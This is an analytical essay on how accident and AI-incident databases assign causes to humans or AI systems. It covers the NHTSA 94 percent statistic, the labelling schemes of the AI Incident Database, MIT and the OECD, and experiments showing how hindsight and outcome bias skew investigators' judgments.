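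The study compared investigation manuals, so it shows what investigators are told to look for but not what they would have found with different instructions. The three authors later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators, who described many other pressures on their work, including a tendency to stop the analysis once they reached a cause that already had a practical remedy.

HFACS statistics may partly reflect what investigators chose to examine. Most studies find few causes at the supervisory and organisational levels, which Ergai attributes to investigators seldom examining them. By contrast, a study of Norwegian offshore accidents placed 74 percent of causes at the organisational level and 4 percent at the level of unsafe acts. Offshore accidents may be different, or Norwegian investigators may have asked more questions about management. The codes alone cannot show which explanation is right,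 even when coders agree closely.

### The 94 percent

The best-known statistic about human error on the road comes from a study that required investigators to assign each crash a single "critical reason". The investigators, working for NHTSA, examined a sample of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. In a 2015 report for NHTSA, Santokh Singh calculated that investigators had assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94 percent of crashes. Vehicles and the environment, which included roads and weather, accounted for about 2 percent each, and the rest were unknown.

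The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable, and is often the last failure in the chain of events. If a driver with worn brakes looks away on a badly designed bend, the investigator records the glance as the critical reason. Singh warned that the critical reason was not meant to be read as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault. Investigators in the survey also recorded other factors, but the 94 percent figure excludes them.

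The critical-reason rule is particularly unsuited to accidents in which a person and an automated system both failed. The person supervising the system is meant to be the last safeguard, so coders who record the last failure will tend to name that person even when a software fault came first.

Singh's warning was often left out when others repeated the number. In 2017 Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao introduced the federal guidance on automated driving by stating that human error was the major factor in 94 percent of fatal crashes. Her statement replaced "critical reason" with "major factor" and applied a figure from a sample of mostly non-fatal crashes to fatal ones. NHTSA's website and companies developing self-driving cars also used the figure to suggest how many crashes automation might prevent. It suited them because blaming drivers shifted responsibility away from the regulator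 and helped the companies sell automation. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB, urged the Department of Transportation to stop using the figure because it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility for safety.

In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, used the same survey to estimate what automation might achieve. It concluded that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of the crashes if all they did was see better than people and never become incapacitated. They would prevent most of the others only if designers also made them put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

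## How AI incident databases assign a cause

The investigators behind the 94 percent figure at least examined the crashes they classified. People who catalogue AI incidents work mostly from news stories, court papers and company statements, and they use a program to assign many of the causal labels. Researchers and policymakers then count the labels to see which failures are most common.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a simple case that shows how much the assigned cause depends on the labelling rules. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT's fabrication and the lawyer's failure to catch it were both but-for causes, so this was a mixed failure.

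### From news story to incident record

Anyone can submit an article or document to the AI Incident Database (AIID). According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor saves the source as a "report" and attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one. An event qualifies as an incident only if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the system, its developer, its deployer and whoever was harmed.

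Under these rules, the lawyer's brief is an incident because he filed it. If he had caught the invented cases in a private draft, the error would normally have counted as a product error. The lawyer is recorded as the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that used the system.

Atherton and McGregor say that the database records public allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are in dispute, and an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise the record or remove it. This approach is sensible for editors who have no access to logs or witnesses. They did not try to settle whether Kiro or a misconfigured role caused Amazon's outage, and could not have done so without that access.

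For the entry test, editors ask whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but they do not have to ask whether it would have happened without a person's mistake. The deployer field doesn't show whether a person made a mistake either, because editors complete it whether or not the deployer did anything wrong. If editors apply the test correctly, AI is a probable but-for cause of every incident in the database, including those that someone later labels "human".

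### Technical causes

AIID hosts several taxonomies that outside researchers have applied to its incidents. One, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), deals with technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and which technical failures contributed to the harm. They can choose several failures, and they mark each one as "known" if it almost certainly contributed or "potential" if it probably did. They also copy the passage that supports each label and can add an explanation.

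These markings show how much of the analysis is inference. On the AI Incident Database's page for the taxonomy, the most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. This means a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from, which a reporter can often see from the outcome. The most common potential failure is "limited dataset", with 26 incidents, and it is not among the five most common known failures. Reporters seldom see training data, so annotators have to guess at it from how the system failed.

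An annotator could label ChatGPT's invented cases a "misinformation generation hazard", but GMF has no label for a lawyer's failure to check them. GMF is useful for finding technical faults but of little use for comparing them with human ones. By 2024, annotators had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

### The entity "presented as" the main cause

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies about 1,600 incidents from AIID. Its causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (AI, human or other), intent (intentional, unintentional or other) and timing (before deployment, after deployment or other). AIID displays automatically generated labels from this taxonomy for 988 incidents.

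| Field | Labels in AIID |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

The AI Incident Database gives the entity label to whatever "is presented as" the main cause, as it did in the Minab entry. That wording comes from the taxonomy's original purpose, which was to classify risks, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. A researcher classifying papers about what AI might do can only record what each author presents as the cause. When a program applies the same wording to news of actual incidents, it records which cause the coverage emphasised.

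The definitions also overlap. "AI" covers harm from a system's own decisions or actions, such as generating harmful content, while "human" covers "improper use of AI systems". Both definitions fit the lawyer's brief. "Human" also covers choosing poor training data, so a biased hiring tool could go under either heading. Ambiguous cases belong in "other", but only eight of the 988 incidents are there. The Tempe crash, Minab and the Kiro outage are all hard to assign to one heading, so probably at least 1 percent of incidents are ambiguous. The program that classifies incidents probably puts some of these under "AI" or "human" instead of "other".

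In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes his program, which sends all the reports on an incident to a version of Claude. The model summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns the causal labels. It then rates the severity of the harms using only a structured list of them, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original articles contributed to errors. But the model still reads that commentary when it assigns the causal labels. Commentary is likely to distort those labels more than the severity ratings, because a columnist is more likely to argue about who was at fault than about how many people were hurt.

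The program stores a short justification for each label, which makes mistakes easier to trace. Mylius reported that in early spot-checks, the program's severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents. He gave no such figure for causes.

An update from the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added a diagram of several potential causes to each incident, with notes on ambiguities and alternative interpretations. Someone who opens the record for the lawyer's brief might therefore find both causes. But most people will look at the charts, which use the single entity label. The tracker's results have appeared in Time magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report.

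One chart from the MIT AI Risk Initiative shows that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Many of the people behind the increase were probably criminals using AI to deceive others, since the shares of intentional incidents and of fraud and scams also rose every year. A reader could wrongly conclude that operators were getting more careless, but better training for operators would do nothing to stop these criminals. The initiative calls such trends "indicative" and says they need further checking.

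### The OECD's causal test

The program behind the OECD's monitor classifies each event as an incident or only a hazard. The OECD's definition of an incident covers cases where the "development, use or malfunction" of AI leads to harm "directly or indirectly". Misuse of a system that works perfectly can therefore count as an incident if it leads to harm.

The program's short rationale is the closest thing to a causal finding. In one OECD entry, about a fake image that damaged someone's reputation, the rationale was that the AI-generated content "directly contributed to the harm". This is true, but a person also had to make and spread the image. Another OECD entry, on apps that identify mushrooms, has fields for the type of harm, the system's task and its autonomy (how far it acts without people). The autonomy field indicates that a person makes the final decision, but not whether anyone made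 it badly. The lawyer's brief would count as an incident if the program classified the use of ChatGPT as having led to harm, and his failure to check would appear only in the text, if at all. The program can also get the main classification wrong, as it did when it labelled the Minab strike a hazard.

The OECD's proposed form for reporting AI incidents has better questions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. A company could draw on its own records to fill in the form, but a program reading the news often could not answer the questions, however well designed they were.

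### Causes that outsiders cannot know

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable. It distinguishes facts that are unavailable to editors from facts that are unattainable for anyone. A company may have logs that it will not publish. If it kept no logs, or lost them, even a law that forced it to report everything would not recover the information.

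A causal claim is also hard to establish because it is counterfactual. It depends on what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently, which nobody observed. Without ChatGPT, the lawyer would almost certainly not have cited those six cases, but it is much harder to say whether Minab's reviewers would have noticed a school if they had relied less on software. Paeth and colleagues still favor collecting incidents, since air accident investigators face uncertainty too. They recommend methods that record the uncertainty, such as GMF's "known" and "potential" labels. The tracker gives one confidence rating for its whole analysis of an incident, which is less helpful when the harm is certain and the cause is not.

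Companies also have a reason not to disclose the causes of incidents. McGregor, the founder of AIID, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a detailed, honest account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find. The people best placed to explain a failure are therefore reluctant to do so in writing. McGregor is working on ways for companies to collect incidents internally and turn them into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. His explanation fits how Amazon published rebuttals but kept its incident reviews private.

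### Two experts and ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that tested whether models could label incidents as consistently as experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research, working separately, read the reports on ten AIID incidents and classified the incidents. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a "consensus" label for each rating. Eight models classified the same incidents, and the tracker's developers compared the models' answers with the consensus.

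The reviewers often disagreed. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act, or "fair" and "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale. Because there were only ten incidents, a different answer on one could change the EU figure considerably.

For the causal taxonomy, the developers measured agreement between reviewers as the share of exact matches across 30 pooled ratings of entity, intent and timing. This measure does not correct for chance agreement, which is high because nearly every incident is "post-deployment". Two coders who labelled at random in the proportions found in AIID would agree on 94 percent of timing ratings, 58 percent of entity ratings and 50 percent of intent ratings, or about 67 percent of the pooled ratings. The pooled score also does not show how often the reviewers agreed on whether a person or an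 AI was the main cause, which is the rating that matters for mixed failures.

Every model "comfortably" beat the human baseline for causes, and the developers concluded that this taxonomy was the easiest for the models. But the models could only do this if the two experts had scored well below the maximum, so the result is also evidence that the experts disagreed about causes fairly often, even with timing included.

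### Agreeing with a consensus

The comparison between models and experts also favoured the models. The models were scored on how well they matched labels that two people had discussed and corrected, while the human baseline was the agreement between two people working alone, each of whom made mistakes.

Suppose that two reviewers and a model are equally good. Each gives the right answer to a two-way question 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewers will agree on 68 percent of incidents, being both right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. If they discuss the remaining 32 percent and always settle on the right answer, their consensus will be right 96 percent of the time. The model will match that consensus on about 78 percent of incidents:

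0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.04 ≈ 0.78

The model now looks ten points better than the humans, although they are equally good. This apparent advantage shrinks if discussion is less reliable, and disappears if discussion is no better than a coin toss. The tracker's developers describe a model's agreement with the consensus as "comparable" to agreement between two independent experts. The pilot results largely support that description, but the two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the models classify incidents as well as the experts do. Some models may still be as good or better.

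A fairer test treats the model as one more rater and compares it with each person separately. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) did this for a simpler task than assigning causes, which was deciding whether incidents matched a topic. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between two people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, it was 0.68 and 0.81. Each average came from at most six pairs of raters, too few to establish that the model was as good as a person. But the method is sound, and MIT's developers could apply it to the ratings they already have.

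Models do not always reach the level of agreement researchers set as a reference, even when compared with a consensus. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified the work tasks involved in 100 incidents, and its kappa with the researchers' consensus was 0.76, below their reference level.

A human reviewer's final labels may also reflect what AI models concluded. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a study of security risks in language-model software, one reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the consensus of a group of models. The reviewer disagreed with that consensus on 75 percent of the incidents, or about 900, but overruled it on only 553 in the final labels. The reviewer therefore seems to have switched to the models' answer on roughly 350 incidents. With only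 one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the models were right or the reviewer deferred to them. A model's agreement with labels produced this way is partly agreement with other models.

The MIT developers had a related problem with the EU risk levels, on which four of the eight models did worse than chance. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes and suggest clearer instructions, then tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. Opus 4.6 scored highest and matched or beat the human baseline on all five taxonomies. Because the developers had used those incidents to write the instructions, the improvement may not carry over to other incidents, and they plan to keep a separate set for future checks.

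They also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 gave the same answers 94 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, 69 percent. Yet Haiku was among the models that beat the human baseline for severity most decisively, which suggests the baseline was low.

### Agreeing about a news story

A much larger pilot with a fairer comparison still would not show whether the assigned causes were right. The MIT reviewers were told to ignore anything they knew about an incident and use only the reports they were given. That is the right way to test whether a person and a model read the same text alike. But if the text is wrong or incomplete, good readers will agree on a wrong or incomplete cause, as coders working from any one of the Tempe headlines would have done.

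AIID's rules make early coverage important. When sources are equally good, Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a new record on the earliest one without a paywall. Editors can add later findings, but an investigation may take years, and most incidents are never investigated. The MIT developers concluded that their method had "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", though they had measured agreement rather than accuracy.

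Database developers could test the accuracy of their cause labels on incidents that investigators later examined thoroughly. Coders would label each incident using only the first week's coverage, and the developers would compare those labels with all the causes the investigators found. In the Tempe crash, a coder who wrote only "human" or only "AI" would have been only half right.

### Higher figures from inside companies

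Engineers with access to internal records can reach much higher agreement. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents over three months in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. Engineers with logs, dashboards and postmortem reports assigned each incident to one of four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, operations or the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. The study reports a kappa of 0.89.

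That figure comes from 31 incidents that were labelled twice, and its margin of error runs from 0.75 to 1. Ranganathan and colleagues do not say who did the second labelling, so some engineers may have been agreeing with their own earlier labels. The engineers had also refined their rulebook together after a trial round. That is good practice for keeping a team's records consistent, but it does not show that engineers elsewhere would agree with them.

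When an incident had several causes, the rule was to choose the one that appeared first in the written summary. Any two readers will agree on which cause that is, so the rule raises reliability. But it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true, because a different author might have put another cause first, and the incident would then have gone into another category.

The four categories also do not include human error, although people were surely involved. Misconfigured deployment templates accounted for about 8 of the 31 infrastructure incidents, and missing or misconfigured headers for about 20 of the 25 model configuration incidents. People presumably caused many of these errors, either directly or through software they wrote. Microsoft's engineers can still use the categories, since automatic header checks will help no matter who or what caused the error, but a researcher could not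 use them to compare human and technical causes.

Bajaj reports perfect agreement between two coders on 20 incidents, including four ambiguous ones. The paper discloses that the second coder wrote a related paper on AI failures, which Bajaj cites. Coders who already think about failures in the same way may agree on cases that would divide strangers. Even with an unconnected coder, 20 matches out of 20 would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14 percent. Only 36 of the 50 incidents in Bajaj's collection are verifiable public events, and the rest are synthetic composites.

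Bajaj's six categories cover system failures, so the lawyer's brief goes under "Safety & Compliance" because nothing in the system verified the citations. This is a reasonable way to find a technical remedy, but it records the lawyer's failure to check the citations as a missing software feature. Every coder who follows the rules will classify the case the same way.

### What happens when coders must choose

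Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, and coders must label the cause of each as either "human" or "AI". A person alone caused 20, an AI system alone caused 20, and the other 60 were mixed cases, in which the harm would not have occurred without both failures. If coders label 70 percent of the mixed cases "human", perhaps because the person had the last chance to prevent the harm, the database will list 62 incidents under "human" and 38 under "AI".

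| Labelling rule | Human | AI | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual causes | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| One label, 70% of mixed cases to "human" | 62 | 38 | Not shown |
| One label, 30% of mixed cases to "human" | 38 | 62 | Not shown |
| Every label that applies | 80 | 80 | 60, counted in both |

The database now shows 62 human failures and 38 AI failures. Anyone using it to set priorities would favour training, warnings and discipline for operators over changes to the systems. But preventing the AI failures would have averted 80 of the harms, and preventing the human failures would also have averted 80. Because each incident gets only one label, more than half of the incidents that better systems could have stopped are counted as human failures. If coders had a different habit and put only 30 percent of the mixed cases under "human", the priorities would reverse for the same incidents. If all coders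 shared either habit, they would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1.

Remedies that change how people and systems work together are the most neglected, because no category corresponds to them. They include alarms that sound early enough for a driver to respond, approval steps before an agent deletes something, and workloads that leave reviewers time to check. For the lawyer, the best remedy might be a drafting tool that requires him to open each case before citing it.

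*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) analysed 499 public incidents, found that most were "caused by use-related issues" and called for priority to go to non-technical remedies. The finding may be right, because deliberate misuse is common. But journalists can find out how someone used a tool much more easily than why a model failed, so public reports would tend to attribute incidents to use in any case. Use-related problems can also have technical remedies. For example, a developer can stop its software from cloning a stranger's voice.

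If coders could choose every label that applies, the databases would show which incidents had mixed causes. The percentages would add up to more than 100, but they would describe the incidents more accurately. In AIID, a simple "AI" label would apply to every incident, because the database only accepts incidents that involve AI. The labels would have to be more specific, such as "false output", "user did not check" and "no approval step". More specific labels would probably lower agreement between coders, as they did with HFACS, so databases would need to publish a separate agreement figure for each label.

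The MIT developers suggest graded labels, which score how relevant each category is. These would help only if the scores were independent, so that the person and the AI could both score highly. If coders had to divide 100 percent between the two and labeled each mixed case 70 percent human and 30 percent AI, the totals would again be 62 and 38. The mixed cases would still be identifiable in the individual records, but not from the totals alone.

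## How a bad outcome changes investigators' judgments

Coders who tend to record the cause as "human" in mixed cases may be reacting partly to how those cases ended. Nearly every case in an incident database ended badly or almost did, so readers seldom see the same conduct followed by a good result. Psychologists can make that comparison by giving people versions of one case that differ only in the ending.

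### Three founding experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first of these experiments in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four groups also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a probability that was higher, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, if they believed it had happened.

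Students' beliefs about who had won changed which facts they considered relevant. Those who thought the British had won rated the remark that British officers had learned caution only after defeats at 5.78 on a seven-point scale of relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Fischhoff then asked 80 students who had read an outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his work, with 890 participants, and two failures. But the case for hindsight bias rests on more than one paper, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* (Motavalli and Nestel, 2016) cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it.

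In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people the same odds that the decision-maker had known, to isolate outcome bias. Twenty American students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

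In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The effect was larger, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary), and appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey accepted that an outcome can be legitimate evidence. If someone judging a decision does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect there were warning signs. An accident investigator can use that argument on the first day, but it weakens as logs and interviews come in.

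In the third experiment, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where an anaesthetic had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

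This bias can make reviewers look more reliable. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarises a talk by Frederick Cheney, one of the three researchers, about pairs of reviewers who had read the same malpractice claims. The pairs agreed only slightly about the care when the injury was temporary, but their agreement was fair to good when it was permanent. The higher agreement may reflect a shared tendency to condemn care that ended badly.

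### Patient-safety investigators

In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) tested judgments closer to a finding of cause. They recruited 212 people through the social media site X: 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Thirty of the experts had worked in healthcare, completed at least ten investigations and trained in patient safety or investigation. The other 11 had non-clinical backgrounds, such as research.

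Participants read three fictitious hospital incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, each followed by an investigation's findings. The researchers kept the events and contributing factors the same for everyone and varied only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Each participant saw one incident with each outcome. Participants rated the incidents on five-point scales and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive.

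| | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility for causing the incident | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Public choosing a punitive recommendation | 25 of 100 | 27 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Healthcare staff choosing one | 9 of 71 | 9 of 71 | 18 of 71 |
| Experts choosing one | 6 of 41 | 5 of 41 | 10 of 41 |

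A death raised the responsibility rating by 0.26 points on a five-point scale compared with little or no harm (margin of error 0.11 to 0.41). This effect was small, and who was judging mattered more. Members of the public rated staff 0.85 points more responsible than clinical experts did, and people who had been victims of an incident, or had a close relative who had been, gave ratings 0.50 points higher than others.

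Avoidability ratings were high at every level of severity and did not rise with it. Participants seem to have recognised that a death does not make a fall easier to prevent, yet they held the staff more responsible when a fall was fatal. Lea and colleagues suggest that hindsight bias may have raised all the avoidability ratings, since every participant knew that something had gone wrong. Their experiment could not test this, because no group judged the staff's conduct without knowing the result.

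Severity had its largest effect, 0.63 points, on how important people judged it to investigate. This bias therefore influences which incidents are investigated, before any investigator is appointed. A flaw in a hospital's procedures may go unexamined as long as no patient is seriously harmed.

Forty participants chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, and 62 did when the patient died. The balance between recommendations aimed at individuals and those aimed at the system hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants evidently added a punishment to an otherwise similar list of recommendations.

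Lea and colleagues concluded that experts showed these biases less than the public did. Experts did hold staff less responsible on average, but this doesn't show that a death affected their judgments less. The share of experts choosing a punitive recommendation rose by about ten percentage points between the mildest and worst outcomes, compared with nine points for the public. With only 41 experts, ten points is just four people, so the sample is too small to establish whether expertise protects against the bias.

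Like the HFACS coders, the participants worked from evidence that others had already gathered. *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies* (Woodcock, Drury and colleagues, 2005) had criticised earlier research on bias for the same limitation. An investigator who knows that a patient died may look for different evidence, and a questionnaire about finished findings would miss that. Lea and colleagues argue that small biases could add up over the many decisions in an investigation, which is plausible but untested.

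### Doctors who did not know the ending

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included the comparison that Lea's study lacked. In it, 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners read four cases and were told at random of a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The table shows, for three of the cases, the share of doctors who rated the care adequate.

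| Case | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no difference to doctors' judgments. In the abdominal pain case, where the care was good, a bad outcome led many doctors to criticize it. In the chest pain case, where the care was poor, doctors who did not know the outcome were almost as critical as those who knew it was bad. Those who knew it was good were more lenient, so knowing the outcome can lead doctors to overlook mistakes as well as exaggerate them.

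Doctors who knew that the abdominal pain case had ended badly put the chance of such an outcome at 32 percent, compared with 15 percent among those who were not told the outcome. Years of experience did not reduce this effect. Seniority also made no difference in Banham-Hall and Stevens's study of case-note reviews, which St Emlyn's summarises in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*.

Focus groups give some idea of what readers are thinking. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave doctors in north-west England and north Wales a psychiatric case based on a real homicide inquiry. The doctors first discussed its risks without knowing the ending. Halfway through, the researchers told each group that the case had ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident.

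The doctors kept to the treatment plans they had favoured, but learning the outcome changed how they read the case. Those who learned of a homicide put more emphasis than before on the parts of a letter that concerned danger to others. Those who learned that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. These results are preliminary and come from a sample of ten, but they match the shift in which facts Fischhoff's students judged relevant.

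### The ignored alert

Suppose an AI system monitors patients on a hospital ward and sends a nurse 500 alerts a month, five of them for real emergencies. The nurse glances at one of those five and dismisses it as false, and the patient dies. A proper check would have saved him. If the nurse would have made that check with fewer false alarms, the dismissal and the false alarms were both but-for causes of the death, and this was a mixed failure.

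The investigator starts from the death and works backwards. The alert was the last warning before the death, so it goes into the file, while the other 499 stay in the system unless somebody asks for them. The alert now seems more important than it did on the ward, just as the letter seemed more important to the doctors who had heard about the homicide. The investigator also knows that the alert was real, whereas the nurse knew only that about one in a hundred was and could not tell this one from the rest.

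If the alerts all looked alike, the nurse could be sure of catching this one only by checking every alert, which would take 83 hours a month at ten minutes each. Investigators can easily overlook this and write that the nurse should have intervened, because by this point intervening seems to require only one check. The hospital may well decide that catching five emergencies justifies the 83 hours, but then it has to pay for extra staff rather than just tell the nurse to be more careful.

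It remains true that a check would have saved the patient. Hindsight distorts the next judgment, that the nurse should have checked, because that depends on what the nurse could have known. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". In *Hindsight bias*, he credits Wohlstetter's book with showing how this led people to blame the naval commander for missing signals buried in noise. Similarly, to judge how conspicuous the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was, one would need to know how many other notes the tool contained.

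No study appears to have tested how knowing the outcome affects trained investigators' judgments of incidents involving AI. Lea's experts had that training, but their cases involved no AI. The nearest experiments with AI used mock jurors, who judged a radiologist less harshly after learning the AI's error rates, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Investigators might react the same way to the 495 false alerts, but nobody has shown that they do.

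### Whether designers suffer from it too

Hindsight can also bias investigators against the people who built the system. If they had set it to send fewer alerts and it had missed the emergency, an investigator would probably conclude that they should have made it more sensitive. The file would not include the hundreds of false alarms that their setting had spared the nurse.

Investigators could judge Uber's one-second braking delay unfairly in the same way, because any needless emergency stop it prevented left no crash to investigate. Other criticisms of Uber's design don't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have predicted that some people would cross a road away from a crosswalk.

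Investigators do not always lean towards blaming the person. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) gave professional investigators a mock workplace incident and told them that either a worker or a piece of equipment had a history of being unsafe. Both kinds of information biased their findings. MacLean varied reputation, not outcome, but the experiment suggests that investigators could unfairly blame a machine with a bad reputation.

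Operators probably still fare worse than designers. According to the research that Motavalli and Nestel review, hindsight bias leads people to prefer simple explanations that hold whoever was closest to the outcome responsible. That person is usually the operator, whereas a whole team may have made the design decision years earlier.

A company that investigates its own product may also judge its designers leniently. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes an experiment in which people who lost money on a fictitious share purchase rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than before. The evidence on why people do this is inconclusive, but engineers might similarly find an operator's mistake obvious and their own impossible to foresee. None of these experiments varied an outcome and then asked for separate judgments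 of an operator and a designer, so they cannot show how much those judgments differ.

Judging designers unfairly also does practical harm, because engineers who make the system more sensitive after every missed emergency will cause more false alerts.

### Withholding the outcome

Warning investigators about hindsight bias is unlikely to be enough. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome when he asked them to, and Motavalli and Nestel report that nobody has shown that knowing about hindsight bias reduces it. MacLean reduced bias among professionals with a lesson on "tunnel vision", the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. But that bias came from information about a worker's or machine's past, and the lesson may not reduce bias that comes from knowing someone died.

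A more promising approach is to have someone judge the operator's conduct before learning how the case ended. Plaum's results are the closest test of this. In the abdominal pain case, withholding a bad outcome nearly doubled the share of doctors who found the care adequate, and in the chest pain case, withholding a good outcome made doctors stricter. But those doctors read short written cases rather than carrying out investigations. Lea and colleagues list this kind of blinding among the remedies that still need testing on investigations.

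Blinding would be hard, because reviewers may infer from the existence of a file that something went wrong. To counter this, an organisation could mix in files from uneventful shifts. For the Tempe crash, a reviewer might have watched several clips of Vasquez looking down, without knowing which one came just before the collision. The reviewer would probably have objected most to the 26.5-second glance, during which nothing happened, and might have concluded that the problem was the whole shift and Uber's failure to check the videos. Each clip would have to stop before any impact, since Motavalli and Nestel warn that replaying events through to their outcome can increase hindsight bias.

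Whoever prepares the file can also bias the reviewers. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* explains that in clinical trials, a summary written by someone who knows which treatment a patient received can mislead a committee that does not. For an AI system, the safest file would be the complete record of a fixed period, chosen by a rule the organisation set in advance.

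A reviewer who has not been told about a death can judge whether dismissing an alert was reasonable, but cannot determine what caused the death. The review therefore needs two stages. The reviewer would first write down a judgment of the conduct, then learn the outcome and help establish the cause. Anyone who changed the first judgment would have to explain what new fact, other than the death, justified the change.

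### Rebuilding the operator's view

Investigators who already know the outcome can try to reconstruct what the operator could see at each moment. They ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, an approach described in *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report*, a post on an aviation forum. For the nurse, this would mean finding out what the screen showed when the alert arrived, how many alerts had already come that day and which other patients needed attention.

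The reconstruction recovers facts that a list of errors leaves out, so it is useful whether or not it removes the bias. But the person choosing which details to include still knows about the death. Motavalli and Nestel found consistent experimental support for only one way of reducing hindsight bias, which is to explain how the same events could have ended differently. The investigator might describe how the nurse's shift could have passed without harm. Two or three such explanations are enough, since people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the outcome was inevitable.

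### Comparing cases that ended well

Baron and Hershey observed that people do not usually investigate decisions that turn out well. For the ward, an investigator could draw a random sample of similar alerts that preceded no harm and see what the nurses did with them. If the nurses dismissed 95 percent after a glance, the nurse in the fatal case was following normal practice, and the hospital should look at the alerts and the workload. If they properly checked 95 percent, this nurse's dismissal was unusual and needs its own explanation.

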